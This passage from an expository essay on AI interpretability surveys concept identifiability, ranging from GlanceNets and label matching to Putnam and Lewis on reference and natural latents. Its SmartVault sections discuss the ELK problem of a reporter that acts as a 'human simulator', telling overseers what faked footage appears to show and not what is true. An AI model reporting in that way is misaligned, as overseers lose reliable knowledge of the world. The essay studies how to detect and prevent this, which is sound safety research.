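GlanceNets are image classifiers that first compute a set of readable concepts and then classify the image from those concepts alone. Marconato and colleagues, who proposed GlanceNets, consider a representation interpretable if a model and its user can communicate through it, which requires both to give it similar meanings. Since nobody can observe the user's internal representation directly, they make what they call a critical assumption, that the user understands some of the true factors and that these can stand in for the user's representation.

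Their examples are the position, shape and colour of simple drawn objects, and the hair colour and nose size of celebrities in photographs. They accept that there are some factors people do not understand, and GlanceNets have a separate group of opaque variables for these.

The assumption replaces a target nobody can observe with one researchers can measure. Marconato and colleagues call a set of learned variables aligned if each one depends on a single factor that people understand and always rises, or always falls, as that factor increases. Alignment is stricter than disentanglement. For example, the square of the cup's position is disentangled but not aligned.

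One reason to recover factors instead of learning concepts directly from labels is that a variable trained on labels can also pick up information unrelated to its concept, a problem known as concept leakage. *GlanceNets* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used labels to train one variable to represent the handwritten digit 4 and another to represent 5. These two variables could then be used to sort the other digits into odd and even significantly better than chance. Adding more labels for 4 and 5 does not fix this leakage.

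This supports separating the factors before naming them, though GlanceNets do not strictly follow that order. They use labels for some factors during training, because the factors cannot be separated using unlabelled, independent images alone.

### Matching names to variables

Fokkema and colleagues treat the matching step as a statistical problem. They assume that a method has recovered the true factors and that the human concepts are those same factors, in both cases up to order and a separate transformation of each factor. Each concept then depends on exactly one learned variable.

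To find the variable that matches a concept, they fit the concept's labelled values using all the learned variables at once, with a penalty that removes most variables from the fit. They then choose the one-to-one assignment of concepts to variables with the largest total weight in these fits. In the simplest case, the theorem requires correlations between different learned variables to be below about 0.07. The number of labelled examples sufficient for a correct match grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

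A small calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 recovered factors, each of them independently true in half of all scenes, and one of them is exactly "the diamond is on the pedestal". We know neither which factor it is nor which of its two values means yes, so there are 2,000 candidates and 1,999 of them are wrong. The first correct label eliminates the reversed version of the right factor. Each of the other 1,998 agrees with a random label half the time, so it survives n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of wrong survivors is

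1,998 / 2ⁿ

With 18 labels this is about 0.0076, so the chance that any wrong candidate survives is below 1%. Doubling the number of factors requires only one more label, and 28 labels are enough for a million factors. The calculation assumes the factors are independent, since no number of labels can separate two factors that always agree in the labelled scenes.

The count is very different if recovery stops at an unknown linear mixture, as it does for LeJEPA. Suppose that there are 1,000 Gaussian factors and we want the knife's position. Some weighted sum of the learned variables equals that position:

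w₁ẑ₁ + w₂ẑ₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ẑ₁₀₀₀

Each exact measurement of the knife gives one equation for 1,000 unknown weights, so 500 measurements leave infinitely many solutions. If the factors were already separate, a single exact measurement would almost certainly identify the right variable and its sign.

Yes-or-no labels, such as whether the knife is left of centre, give even less information. For every possible pattern of answers on 900 typical scenes, some choice of weights fits that pattern, so we could get a perfect fit even if the answers were random.

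Ng proved general results of this kind in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. When logistic regression has a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For learners that are unaffected by a rotation of the data, the number grows at least linearly in the worst case. The penalty favours solutions that use few variables. This helps when the knife's position has its own variable, but not when an unknown rotation has spread it over all 1,000.

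The experiments by Fokkema and colleagues show how much the matching step depends on the quality of recovery. They used two encoders, DMS-VAE and iVAE, on the same simulated data with ten factors. Each labelled example gave the values of all ten, which is much more information than a yes or no. The following table gives the results for their linear method:

| Labelled examples | Variables matched wrongly, DMS-VAE | Variables matched wrongly, iVAE |
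|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 56% |
| 20 | 0% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Even a perfect match between concepts and variables may not be very useful. With 10,000 examples, the average R² between the matched variables and the true factors was 0.77 for DMS-VAE and 0.28 for iVAE. An owner who relied on the iVAE encoder would have the right variable for each concept but still get poor answers from it.

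### A modelling language with a category for diamond

The people who posed the diamond-maximizer problem considered an older version of this hope. The difficulty was that an AI's hypotheses could be any programs, so they suggested restricting them to a rich language for describing objects, their causal relations and categories of similar things. The simplest hypothesis in that language that predicts the sensor readings well might already contain diamond as a category. Programmers would know how to find the list of categories and would only have to identify the right entry.

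Programmers could find the category without labelled scenes. One suggestion was to look for the cause of pictures of diamonds. Another was to search by structure for carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, identifying carbon atoms by the smaller parts they contain. Programmers can rerun a structural search whenever the AI revises its model, but if they find the category by inspection, they may have to repeat the work each time.

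Nobody has supplied a transparent language for the models. Dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how a set of variables affect one another over time, were an early and admittedly unrealistic candidate. They can represent any computer with limited memory, so the best network might simulate some other program that models the world, leaving the programmers with an opaque program again. The recovery theorems also restrict the possible models, but they prove what the remaining ones must share, whereas the hope for a transparent language relies on the simplest hypothesis happening to contain the right category.

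### The premises that opponents deny

*Capable agents have learned the structure that matters.* The theorems for fully observed environments do not cover the SmartVault, and Nayebi's results for hidden states guarantee only that an agent represents the distinctions that affect its tasks. These proofs therefore do not show that a particular agent represents a particular hidden fact.

This view assumes that people can recover all the factors. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) argues that there may be too many true factors to learn, while the concepts people want are far fewer. Methods that recover causal factors usually need about as many datasets or environments as there are factors. If there are millions of factors, collecting the datasets would take far more work than providing the 28 labels in the calculation above.

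*Some of the true factors are ones people understand.* The same work finds no obvious reason why the true factors should be natural human concepts such as shape, size or colour. If none of them are, the labels have nothing to match.

*Labels select the right variable.* *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent and its developers have the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Even under these assumptions, the agent is not guaranteed to answer honestly.

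Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce a human simulator. This holds even if every training label is correct, as long as the labelers would make mistakes on some other cases. A supporter of the matching argument can reply that reading an internal variable is different from training an agent on its answers. However, people still use labels to choose the variable, and the labelers' opinion may be one of the recovered factors.

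*A human concept is the same thing as a true factor.* Fokkema and colleagues' theorem and the calculation with 18 labels both depend on this assumption. Marconato, Passerini and Teso no longer relied on it in their 2023 paper.

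## The view that a recovered world still has to be translated

GlanceNets align their variables with the factors behind the images. Marconato and colleagues now consider this a major downside, because people can only understand an explanation whose variables match their own concepts. If they are right, the recovery map can be perfect while the translation map is still unknown. The ELK report had already made a similar argument in 2021. Its version is more general, because it supposes that people have an entire predictive model and still can't translate it into their own concepts.

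### A perfect model with no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues work through a game in which one side proposes a way to train an honest reporter and the other describes a possible case in which it fails. After a few rounds, the problem is human ignorance, because a reporter that reproduces the best human understanding will miss any tampering that exploits physics no human knows. The proposer then suggests improving people's understanding. A speculative technique called imitative generalization would search through the changes people could make to their picture of the world and pick the one that lets them best predict the camera footage. People would then operate the vault and label the results using the improved picture.

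Ideally, the search only adds to the familiar variables, for example by modeling how transistors misbehave, and leaves "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best predictive model contains none of the familiar variables. People could then use it to predict future footage of the vault very accurately, but could not see how to learn anything about the diamond from it.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us a program that simulates our universe, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns its state into video. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program, we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday things. Once someone found the right correspondence, it might be obvious, and our understanding might "click into place". But they want a procedure for recognizing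 the right correspondence in any model, and they don't have one, so they consider themselves no closer to a solution.

They do not discuss identifiability theorems, and applying their argument to those theorems is a reconstruction. It seems a fair one, because the aliens' gift is more generous than anything a theorem offers. It includes the true factors, the laws they follow and the function that turns them into observations, with no rotation or rescaling left over. Someone who has all of this and needs years to find the diamond still has a translation problem. (The complete rules of Conway's Game of Life likewise concern single cells and do not mention gliders, the patterns that travel across its grid.)

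The usual example of such a mismatch is an AI that thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for constructing examples but don't expect it to happen. An AI might also think at a higher level than people do, for instance by predicting a society's future from principles about memes that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about computations that have no short explanation and that a person wouldn't recognize as abstractions at all. Their evidence was that people looking inside the large language models of 2021 could recognize some of the structures there but couldn't recognize many others. They weren't forecasting a mismatch, which this evidence would only weakly support. They want a method that works in the worst case, so the mere possibility of a mismatch counts against a method.

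A recovery theorem would solve part of this problem. If a network's variables match the true factors up to order and sign, the network cannot be encoding those factors in some unreadable way, so its variables are as easy to read as the factors themselves. But if the true factors are the positions of atoms, a perfect learner recovers the positions of atoms, which still have to be translated into the concept a person means.

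### Factors, machine variables and concepts

Marconato and colleagues formalize the gap with three sets of variables. The true factors G cause an observation X. The machine turns X into its own variables M, and a person turns the same X into concepts H, which are what the person's names refer to. The factors have to include everything that determines the observation, but the concepts only have to include what matters to that person, and they vary between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation that the patient wouldn't understand.

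The redness of their ripe apple has no factor of its own, because on their account it is not a cause of the apple's appearance. People still understand the concept because it has been useful to them in evolution and culture.

Colour-blindness is the reverse case, in which factors have no matching concept. Let r and g be the amounts of red and green light from a lamp, and suppose an observer can see only the total, r + g. A machine recovers r and g perfectly. If we replace some of the red light with the same amount of green, both machine variables change but the observer notices nothing. The observer has no word for either variable, but could have one for their sum.

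Marconato and colleagues generalize the definition of alignment from GlanceNets by imagining a person with a set of knobs, one for each factor the person understands. The person turns a knob, watches the machine's variables, and tries to work out which of them deserves the same name. For this to work, each machine variable should have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) is the factor that goes with variable j, and Nⱼ is independent noise. The two conditions are those of GlanceNets, adapted to allow for the noise. The first rules out mixing, so no other factor can change Mⱼ while G_π(j) stays fixed. The second requires a monotone mapping from the factor to the average value of Mⱼ. Both conditions apply equally to the map from the human concepts H to the machine's variables, which is the one that decides whether people can understand the machine.

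They prove that the no-mixing condition holds exactly when the representation is disentangled. This is nearly true by definition, since both mean that fixing one factor shields the variable from all the others. But disentanglement puts no limit on μ. Suppose we divide a shelf into 100 strips, number the strips at random, and let M be the number of the strip the cup is on. M depends only on the cup's position, but someone who slides the cup steadily to the right might see M go from 62 to 7 to 91, and would have no idea what it meant.

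Few recovery theorems allow scrambling this bad. Any continuous invertible function of a single real number is monotone, so the interventional theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues and the theorem behind A-JEPA satisfy both conditions with respect to the true factors. Recovery from time segments may not, since it can return the square of a factor. The problem in the shelf example is therefore not much of a worry for the better theorems, but the problem in the lamp example remains, because there the true factors are themselves the wrong variables for the observer.

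One-to-one matching can also be too strict. A machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, which mixes the two coordinates a person would use, but many people can follow the conversion. Marconato and colleagues therefore allow mixing within a block of related variables if people can work through the transformation in their heads. They have no formal test for this and suggest user studies.

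Matching every variable may not be enough either. Suppose the machine has one variable for the temperature of a piece of metal and another for its colour, but its causal model has no arrow between them. A person who asks what happens to the colour when the metal gets hotter will get the wrong answer, even though both variables are matched correctly.

The framework is awkward to apply to the SmartVault because, in its diagram, the person computes the concepts from the observation. If a thief fakes the footage, the person's variable for "the diamond is on the pedestal" has the value yes, and a machine perfectly aligned with that variable also answers yes, which makes it a human simulator. This does no harm in the setting Marconato and colleagues have in mind, where a person and a machine look at the same image and need to understand each other. But the vault's owner wants to know about the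 diamond itself. That requires a function of the true factors, which alignment with H does not supply when the footage is misleading.

### Identified factors that nobody can interpret

Statisticians had met the same gap in much simpler models, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. These directions are well defined, but often nobody can say what they mean. Moran and Aragam (2026) use this example in their survey of the field, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, to show that identifiability is a prerequisite for statistical estimation but "not sufficient for interpretability".

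They separate whether anyone can interpret a factor at all from whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Seeing which observations a factor affects helps with the first question. If a hidden factor raises the activity of a group of genes that share a biological function, a biologist can name the factor after that function. This depends on the genes already having names and known functions. The same method might distinguish a cup on the left of an image from a knife on the right, because each pixel has a known position, but it gets harder as the factors get further from anything with a label.

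Moran and Aragam point out that meaningful concepts have no formal definition, because what is meaningful depends on the person and the context. "Size" can mean the size of a physical object, a file or a population. All of these measure largeness, but their units aren't comparable. They propose adding information from outside the model, such as concept labels or notes about the environment the data came from.

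They also remark that researchers may not care about the order of the hidden variables, so a theorem may leave that order undetermined. This is harmless for many statistical purposes, but someone looking for the diamond still has to work out which variable represents it.

### Why structure alone does not fix what a word names

Suppose a building has an east vault and a west vault, exactly alike, each with a camera and a diamond. On any night, each diamond is in place with probability 0.9, independently of the other. A network recovers both factors without error and stores them as u and v. If we swap u with v and swap the two camera feeds, we get the same model. Someone who receives the model with nothing labeled, not even the feeds, cannot tell whether u or v represents the east diamond.

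If the east diamond were in place only 80% of the time, a person who knew this could pick out its variable from the frequencies. So structure can sometimes identify a variable when the world is asymmetric. But according to an older argument in philosophy, asymmetry doesn't help if words may name anything at all.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam directed his permutation argument against metaphysical realism. According to his *Realism and Reason* (1977), this view needs at least a determinate relation of reference between the terms of a language and pieces of a world that exists independently of how anyone represents it. Putnam tried to show that true sentences cannot supply that relation. *The model theoretic argument*, a short summary on PhilPapers, gives the example of shuffling the objects in the world so that the word "cat" applies to things that might be cherries.

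We can reinterpret the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal" so that "the diamond" names a certain cherry, "the pedestal" names a certain tree, and "is on" names a relation that holds between the cherry and the tree exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. If we reinterpret all other words in the same way at the same time, every sentence keeps its truth value, including any sentence about how often thieves visit the east vault. No collection of true sentences, however large, could therefore rule out the reinterpretation. Putnam thought the absurdity of this result counted against the realist. He did not conclude that our words have no definite reference.

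The same reasoning applies to ELK. Training a reporter on people's own answers amounts to searching for a dictionary, from human words to the predictor's variables, that makes those answers true. Many dictionaries would do this. One might link "diamond" to an unrelated variable and adjust the other words to compensate. A reporter with that dictionary need not be a human simulator, and its answers are in a sense never lies, since they are all true under its own dictionary, but they are no use to the owner, who has a different dictionary.

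Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found the conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake. He started from the idea that descriptions give words their reference. When a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, the name refers to whoever did them, or came closest. This works well as long as the detective's other words already refer to something. But if we try to give all our words their reference at once, requiring only that our total theory be true, then in almost any world there are countless ways to assign reference that make it true. Lewis concluded that something other than the truth of our theory must constrain reference.

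Putnam had already argued that we have to state any constraint, and that the statement is just more theory, which a suitable shuffle can also make true. Lewis answered that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make our description of it true.

Many philosophers would say that the constraint is causal, and that "diamond" refers to diamonds because the causal chain leading to our use of the word starts with diamonds. Lewis thought that causal theories often work but not always, and he preferred a constraint on the referents themselves. Most classes of things are arbitrary jumbles, and only a few follow real similarities in nature. He made this a matter of degree. Silver things are a more natural class than metal things, metal things are more natural than green things, and all three are far more natural than most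 classes. The intended interpretation is the one with the best trade-off between natural referents and a true theory. The cherry interpretation does badly because the relation it assigns to "is on" is a jumble.

This answers Putnam's shuffle better than it answers the two vaults. The east diamond and the west diamond are equally natural, so we cannot use naturalness to choose between them. Lewis's reply also doesn't imply that words name true factors. He ranks green things fairly low in naturalness, but we have a word for them, and the trade-off allows a word to have a less natural referent when there is good reason for it. The same is presumably true of redness. Lewis also gives no procedure for measuring naturalness. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents could be read as an attempt to replace his ranking with conditions that can be checked mathematically.

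### What a few labels change

A single label is enough to show which variable tracks which vault, provided it comes from a night when exactly one diamond is missing. If both diamonds are in place, or both are gone, u and v are equal and the label doesn't help. Exactly one is missing on 18% of nights, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so it takes labels from 24 random nights to bring the chance of still being unsure below 1%. The owner could also take the east diamond home one evening and see which variable changes.

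Labels are a constraint of the kind Lewis asked for, even though someone might object that they are just more theory. When the owner writes "gone" on Tuesday, that answer is paired with the state the predictor was actually in on Tuesday. Reinterpreting the word does not change the state, so a dictionary has to conform to the pairing.

Labels alone only weakly constrain which concept a person means. Suppose a network has recovered five yes-or-no factors, which gives 32 possible states. If a concept can be any function of the state, there are 2³² possible concepts, more than four billion. Labels for 20 different states leave 2¹², or 4,096. For each of the 12 unlabelled states, half of the remaining concepts apply and half don't, so we have learned nothing about those states. If we insist that the concept is one of the five factors or its opposite, there are only ten candidates, and a few labels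 are usually enough to identify the right one. Labels therefore need to be combined with something like Lewis's naturalness. Recovering the factors can help to supply it, because it gives us variables that are less arbitrary.

Marconato and colleagues make a similar point about whole vocabularies. If an arbitrary invertible map connects a person's 20 yes-or-no concepts to the machine's variables, finding the map might take up to 2²⁰ labelled examples, over a million. If the machine is aligned with the person, the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of concepts, since a single intervention on each concept shows which variable goes with it.

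Labels can also settle which "size" a person means, but only if they cover cases where the possible meanings would lead to different labels. If the largest objects in a set of photographs always have the largest files, even a thousand labels won't show whether the person means object size or file size. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

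The same paper warns against projecting human concepts onto alien structure, as people did when they gave meaningful names to arbitrary clusters of words. This mistake is easy to make with very few labels. If none of 1,000 recovered yes-or-no variables is related to the diamond, about 62 of the variables and their opposites will still fit five random labels by chance. With the 18 labels of the earlier calculation, a chance match becomes unlikely, so failing to find a match starts to be informative.

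The argument from ontology mismatch is the hardest to answer with labels. Suppose the shortest correct translation of "diamond" takes 1,000 bits to write down in some fixed language. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates of that length or shorter. If every wrong candidate failed on half of all scenes, a little over 1,000 random labels would eliminate them. If some fail on only 1% of scenes, it takes about 70,000. The translation may also be much longer than 1,000 bits. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as fields, several layers below the level at which a person counts the people in a room. Each extra layer can make the direct translator more complicated, while the complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human. Once the translator is more complicated than the simulator, a preference for simplicity favours the simulator, which agrees with every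 correct label that people can work out from the footage.

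## The proposal to identify human concepts directly

If we can recover every true factor and still have to translate them into human concepts, full recovery may be the wrong target. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) want theorems about the few concepts people care about, and accept not recovering the rest.

The same team wrote *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, the source of the earlier objection that true factors need not be natural human concepts. They add that people keep inventing concepts, such as that of a mobile phone, so no fixed list of factors will match every concept people may think of later. Causal recovery also usually relies on interventions, which aren't possible for some concepts, such as psychological traits. We can't set a person's shyness to a chosen value, but we can select people who are shy.

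### Concepts as flat slices

As in the earlier theorems, x = f(z) for a differentiable, invertible f, but z can now be any list of d numbers in which the concepts of interest are linear. It doesn't have to be the list of true factors.

A concept is then a matrix A, and it has the value b in every state where

Az = b

These states form an affine subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. If A has a single row a, Rajendran and colleagues call the concept an atom. Redness might be an atom, in which case all objects with the same redness would lie in one affine subspace. "Small dark red object" needs two rows, one for redness and one for size.

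The proposal treats concepts as linear because many experiments have found directions inside language and vision models that correspond to concepts. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because f can bend the space in almost any way. For example, the area of a rectangle is not linear in its width and height, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the width and height, so we can use those two logarithms as z. Hue is more difficult because it runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so no single number can change continuously with hue and still differ for every hue.

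### Locating one concept in two dimensions

The data consist of an unfiltered base dataset and several filtered ones. To make a filtered dataset, someone looks through the base data for examples where the concept has the value b. People misjudge, so the value they perceive is ⟨a, z⟩ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². If p is the density of the base data, the density of the filtered data is proportional to

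p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²)

Take the cup and the knife again, with positions z₁ and z₂, and let the concept be how far the cup is to the right of the knife, c = z₁ − z₂. This is an atom with a = (1, −1). Someone collects one dataset of scenes where the two objects seem to be in the same place (b = 0) and another where the cup seems to be 10 centimetres to the right (b = 10). The noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Subtracting the log densities gives

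log p₁₀ − log p₀ = (c² − (c − 10)²)/50 + constant = 0.4c + constant

The base density has cancelled, so the positions can have any distribution and can depend on each other. The term for how f stretches space also cancels when we move from states to images, as it did in the proofs that compared segments or interventions. A network that learns to distinguish images from the two datasets must therefore compute 0.4c plus a constant. Any two models of this form that fit the data have the same c up to scale and shift.

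Comparing one filtered dataset with the base data is less informative because it gives c²/50 plus a constant, which is the same whether the cup is 5 centimetres to the right or left of the knife.

These datasets don't constrain how the network represents z₁ + z₂, because sliding both objects the same distance doesn't change c. The network has located the concept without recovering either true factor.

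### Seven datasets instead of a thousand

The general theorem covers n atoms whose vectors are linearly independent. It recovers each atom's value up to order, scale, sign and shift. The angles between the vectors remain unknown, as does everything outside their span.

Identifying n concepts with the theorem requires at least n + 2 datasets, one of them unfiltered, and this number is typically enough. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a world with 1,000 hidden dimensions in which we want to identify five concepts. Seven datasets are enough for this, while full causal recovery would take about 1,000.

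For any two concepts, some dataset must select for the first and not the second, because we can't separate concepts that always occur together. The datasets must also select different values of each concept. For redness and size, we could use the base data with a dataset of dark red objects, one of large objects, and one of small, pale red objects.

The low count depends on selecting for several concepts at once, as the third of those datasets does. If each dataset selects for only one concept, the theorem's conditions require two different values per concept. Five concepts then require 11 datasets, still far fewer than 1,000.

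The learner doesn't have to know in advance which concepts each dataset selects for, because the proof shows how to infer this from the datasets' densities. The log-density difference between the base data and a filtered dataset forms a valley that curves along the selected concepts and is flat in all other directions. Counting the flat directions for single datasets and for combinations of them shows which datasets share a concept.

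This also settles which variable corresponds to which concept, a question that remained after DSReg had recovered every factor up to order and sign. No two concepts can have the same pattern of datasets, so someone who remembers selecting for redness in the first and third datasets can look for the variable with that pattern. They can then tell from the values they selected which direction means redder.

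### How well it works in experiments

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 examples each. They trained a network whose last layer could compute only quadratic functions like those above to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base data. The table shows their results for nonlinear mixing, averaged over five runs. The one-to-one score is the measure used for A-JEPA, applied here to concept values.

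| Concepts | Hidden dimensions | R² | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The required number of datasets doesn't grow with the number of hidden dimensions, but at 25 dimensions the results were clearly worse, even with linear mixing. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so in a world with 1,000 dimensions, seven datasets might each have to be very large.

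The team also examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red flower" works somewhat like a filter. The researchers fitted a direction for each of six known properties using rendered images of simple objects, then tested it on other images. Along the shape direction of one model, cubes averaged 8.2, cylinders 2.9, balls −3.6 and ellipsoids −11.8, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.1, so the shapes lie near separate slices.

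If the theorem applied to CLIP, the two models should agree on each concept up to scale and shift. Their values had a correlation of 0.95 for shape and between 0.83 and 0.86 for the three hues, but only 0.53 for object size. For scene orientation, the fitted direction measured how far the scene was turned but not which way. These results are weak evidence for or against the theorem applying to CLIP, because the researchers used labels to find the directions and CLIP's training objective differs from the one in the theory.

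A third experiment treated truthfulness as a linear concept in a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. An existing technique, which adds a fixed "true minus false" direction to the model's internal state, raised the model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 25.7% to 28.8%. The team's version, which adapts the direction to the question, reached 29.5%. With an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, that isn't a clear improvement over the fixed direction.

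### Comparing sharks with turtles

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) does not assume linearity and requires less of the people who sort the data, who only have to group examples into classes, such as sharks and turtles. Its theorems are about the concepts that differ between the classes. The idea comes from psychology, where studies suggest that children learn what defines a category by comparing examples.

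Suppose the class "shark" is linked to the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the class "turtle" to "ocean" and "shell". Among models that fit the data, the method selects those with the fewest links between classes and hidden variables. Under some technical conditions, the learned variables for what is unique to sharks cannot depend on "ocean" or "shell". These variables may still mix "predator" with "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a third class of sleek animals that are not predators would separate the two, because "predator" would then be the only concept unique to sharks.

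To recover every concept that varies between classes, we need, for each concept, a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. We can then recover the concepts up to their order and an invertible function of each. If every breed of dog is described only as furry and barking, no group of breeds meets this condition. Unlike most earlier theorems, if the condition fails for some concepts, this one still guarantees recovery of the rest.

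The concepts also have to be independent within a class. Wings and feathers occur together across the animal kingdom, but among birds, knowing about the wings should give no information about the feathers.

In simulations, the method matched the true concepts better when the data met the conditions on the links than when they did not. The team also tried it on five sets of real images. Changing one learned variable altered a pullover's sleeve length, and changing another altered an ankle boot's heel height. But the researchers named these variables after looking at the pictures, and chose to show the ones that varied most.

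The "concepts" in these theorems are hidden variables of the process that generated the images, so they are true factors. Zheng, Xie and Zhang have no way to target a concept that combines several factors, such as the distance from the cup to the knife, whereas Rajendran and colleagues do. Zheng, Xie and Zhang's theorems do show that we can recover which classes go with which variable, which helps us name the variables. For example, a variable linked to turtles and not to sharks is a good candidate for "shell".

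### Recovering what a task needs

A person could also indicate what matters by choosing a task. Whether a robot picks up a cup depends on the positions of the cup and gripper, but not on the lighting. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* gives conditions under which a network separates the variables that matter to a task from the others.

Without further constraints, a model that fits the data links each task to at least as many learned variables as there are true variables relevant to that task, and the learned variables may also mix in irrelevant factors. A sparsity penalty addresses this by discouraging extra links between tasks and variables. If the model has no more links than the real process has, the learned variables for each task are an invertible function of only the relevant true variables.

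This guarantee applies only to the group of variables as a whole. If the task is to put the cup 10 centimetres to the left of the knife, both positions matter, so recovering the mixed variables a and b from the first section counts as a success. The owner of the SmartVault might get a group of variables that mixes the diamond's location, the state of the lock and the thief's position in any invertible way. To isolate one variable, the owner would need a task that depends on that variable alone.

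People can supply a large pool of candidate tasks without knowing exactly which ones occur in a recording, and a statistical test picks out the right ones and the moments they apply to. Fetching a kettle and fetching a teapot may be unrelated across all recordings, but they are related in the recordings where someone made tea.

In simulations where one fifth of the variables were relevant, the learned group captured most of the information in those variables and little of the rest. The researchers also used tasks such as "wearing a hat" to edit pictures of cats. The edits mostly changed the intended feature when the penalty was used, but also changed things like colour when it wasn't.

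### What people must already be able to do

In all three approaches, people supply the human concept by how they choose or sort the data. Rajendran and colleagues' theorem can be used to find redness only because someone could already pick out red objects, at least roughly.

If people wrote down the value they perceived for every image, ordinary regression would average out their errors and recover the concept. The errors would have to average to zero for each image, but regression would not need linear concepts or Gaussian noise. The theorem is more useful when nobody recorded the values. For example, captions sort images by many concepts at once, and hospitals sort patients by the severity of their illness, but neither produces a table of scores.

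The sorting can also be poor. The theorem allows Gaussian noise of any size if it is independent of the scene. The variance may differ between concepts but must be the same in every dataset that selects for a given concept. If it varies between those datasets too, a second theorem still applies, but the number of concepts, n, must be known in advance, and at least 2n + 1 datasets are needed, or 11 for five concepts. More noise makes learning slower. If the standard deviation in the cup example doubles to 10 centimetres, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the network needs many more images to measure it.

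In practice, a person asked for red objects will usually keep everything that looks red enough, not just objects near one value. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of sorting, though Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of noise. The reason is easy to see for a single concept c. If people keep an image with probability r(c), the log densities of the kept images and the base images differ by log r(c) plus a constant. As long as r rises with c, this difference ranks the images correctly, though it may distort the scale.

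People also don't have to sort by every combination of concepts. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study when two models that agree under the conditions they were trained on must also agree under new ones. Their central quantity is the difference between log densities under two conditions, as in the cup example. The models agree under a new condition exactly when the equations relating these differences in the two models still hold there. With Gaussian filters, selecting for two concepts at once adds the two differences. Two models that agree on the base data, on dark red objects and on large objects must therefore also agree on large, dark red objects.

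Systematic errors, however, become part of the recovered concept if they vary with the scene. Suppose shadows make the cup look further to the right by an amount s, which depends on the lamp. People then select on c + s, and the difference between the two filtered datasets becomes 0.4(c + s) plus a constant. More data only gives a more precise estimate of c + s, the position people perceive. A constant error would do no harm, since the theorem doesn't determine the shift anyway. In the SmartVault, people sorting footage would put a convincing fake among the real diamonds, and the recovered concept would be whether the diamond appears to be there.

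## The claim that different minds arrive at the same concepts

Supporters of a fourth view hope that people can find some concepts without first sorting data by them, because any mind that models the same part of the world well will end up with the same variable.

Wentworth and Lorell are encouraged by how babies learn language. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too few to choose among everything the word might mean, so the baby must have picked out the likely candidates before hearing it. If an AI picks out the same candidates, a few labels might also be enough to show it which one a person means. Wentworth and Lorell try to define these candidates using only probabilities, whereas Lewis relied on a ranking of how natural things are.

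### Natural latents

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias p, the chance of heads. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the other 500. The two halves are related, since many heads in the first half make us expect many in the second. But once we know p, the first half gives us no further information about the second. A hidden variable, or latent, Λ with this property satisfies the mediation condition:

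P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition, redundancy, is that we can recover Λ from either part alone. The share of heads in 500 flips estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is at most about 0.022. The bias therefore comes close to meeting both conditions. A variable that meets both is called a natural latent.

The result of the first flip meets neither condition. We can't recover it from the second half of the flips, and knowing it leaves the two halves almost as closely related as before.

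Whether a variable is natural depends on how we divide the data. If each flip is a separate part, the bias fails the redundancy condition, because an estimate from one flip has a standard error of up to 0.5. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, that we can still recover the latent after dropping any one part. The bias meets this condition, because any 999 flips are enough to recover it. With two parts the conditions are the same, since dropping one part leaves only the other. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* therefore groups the rolls of a biased die into two or three chunks.

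### What one mind can translate from another

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and we can recover Λ′ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

In the exact case, the proof is short. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) and Λ′ = f₂(X₂). The parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which means it is constant once Λ is fixed.

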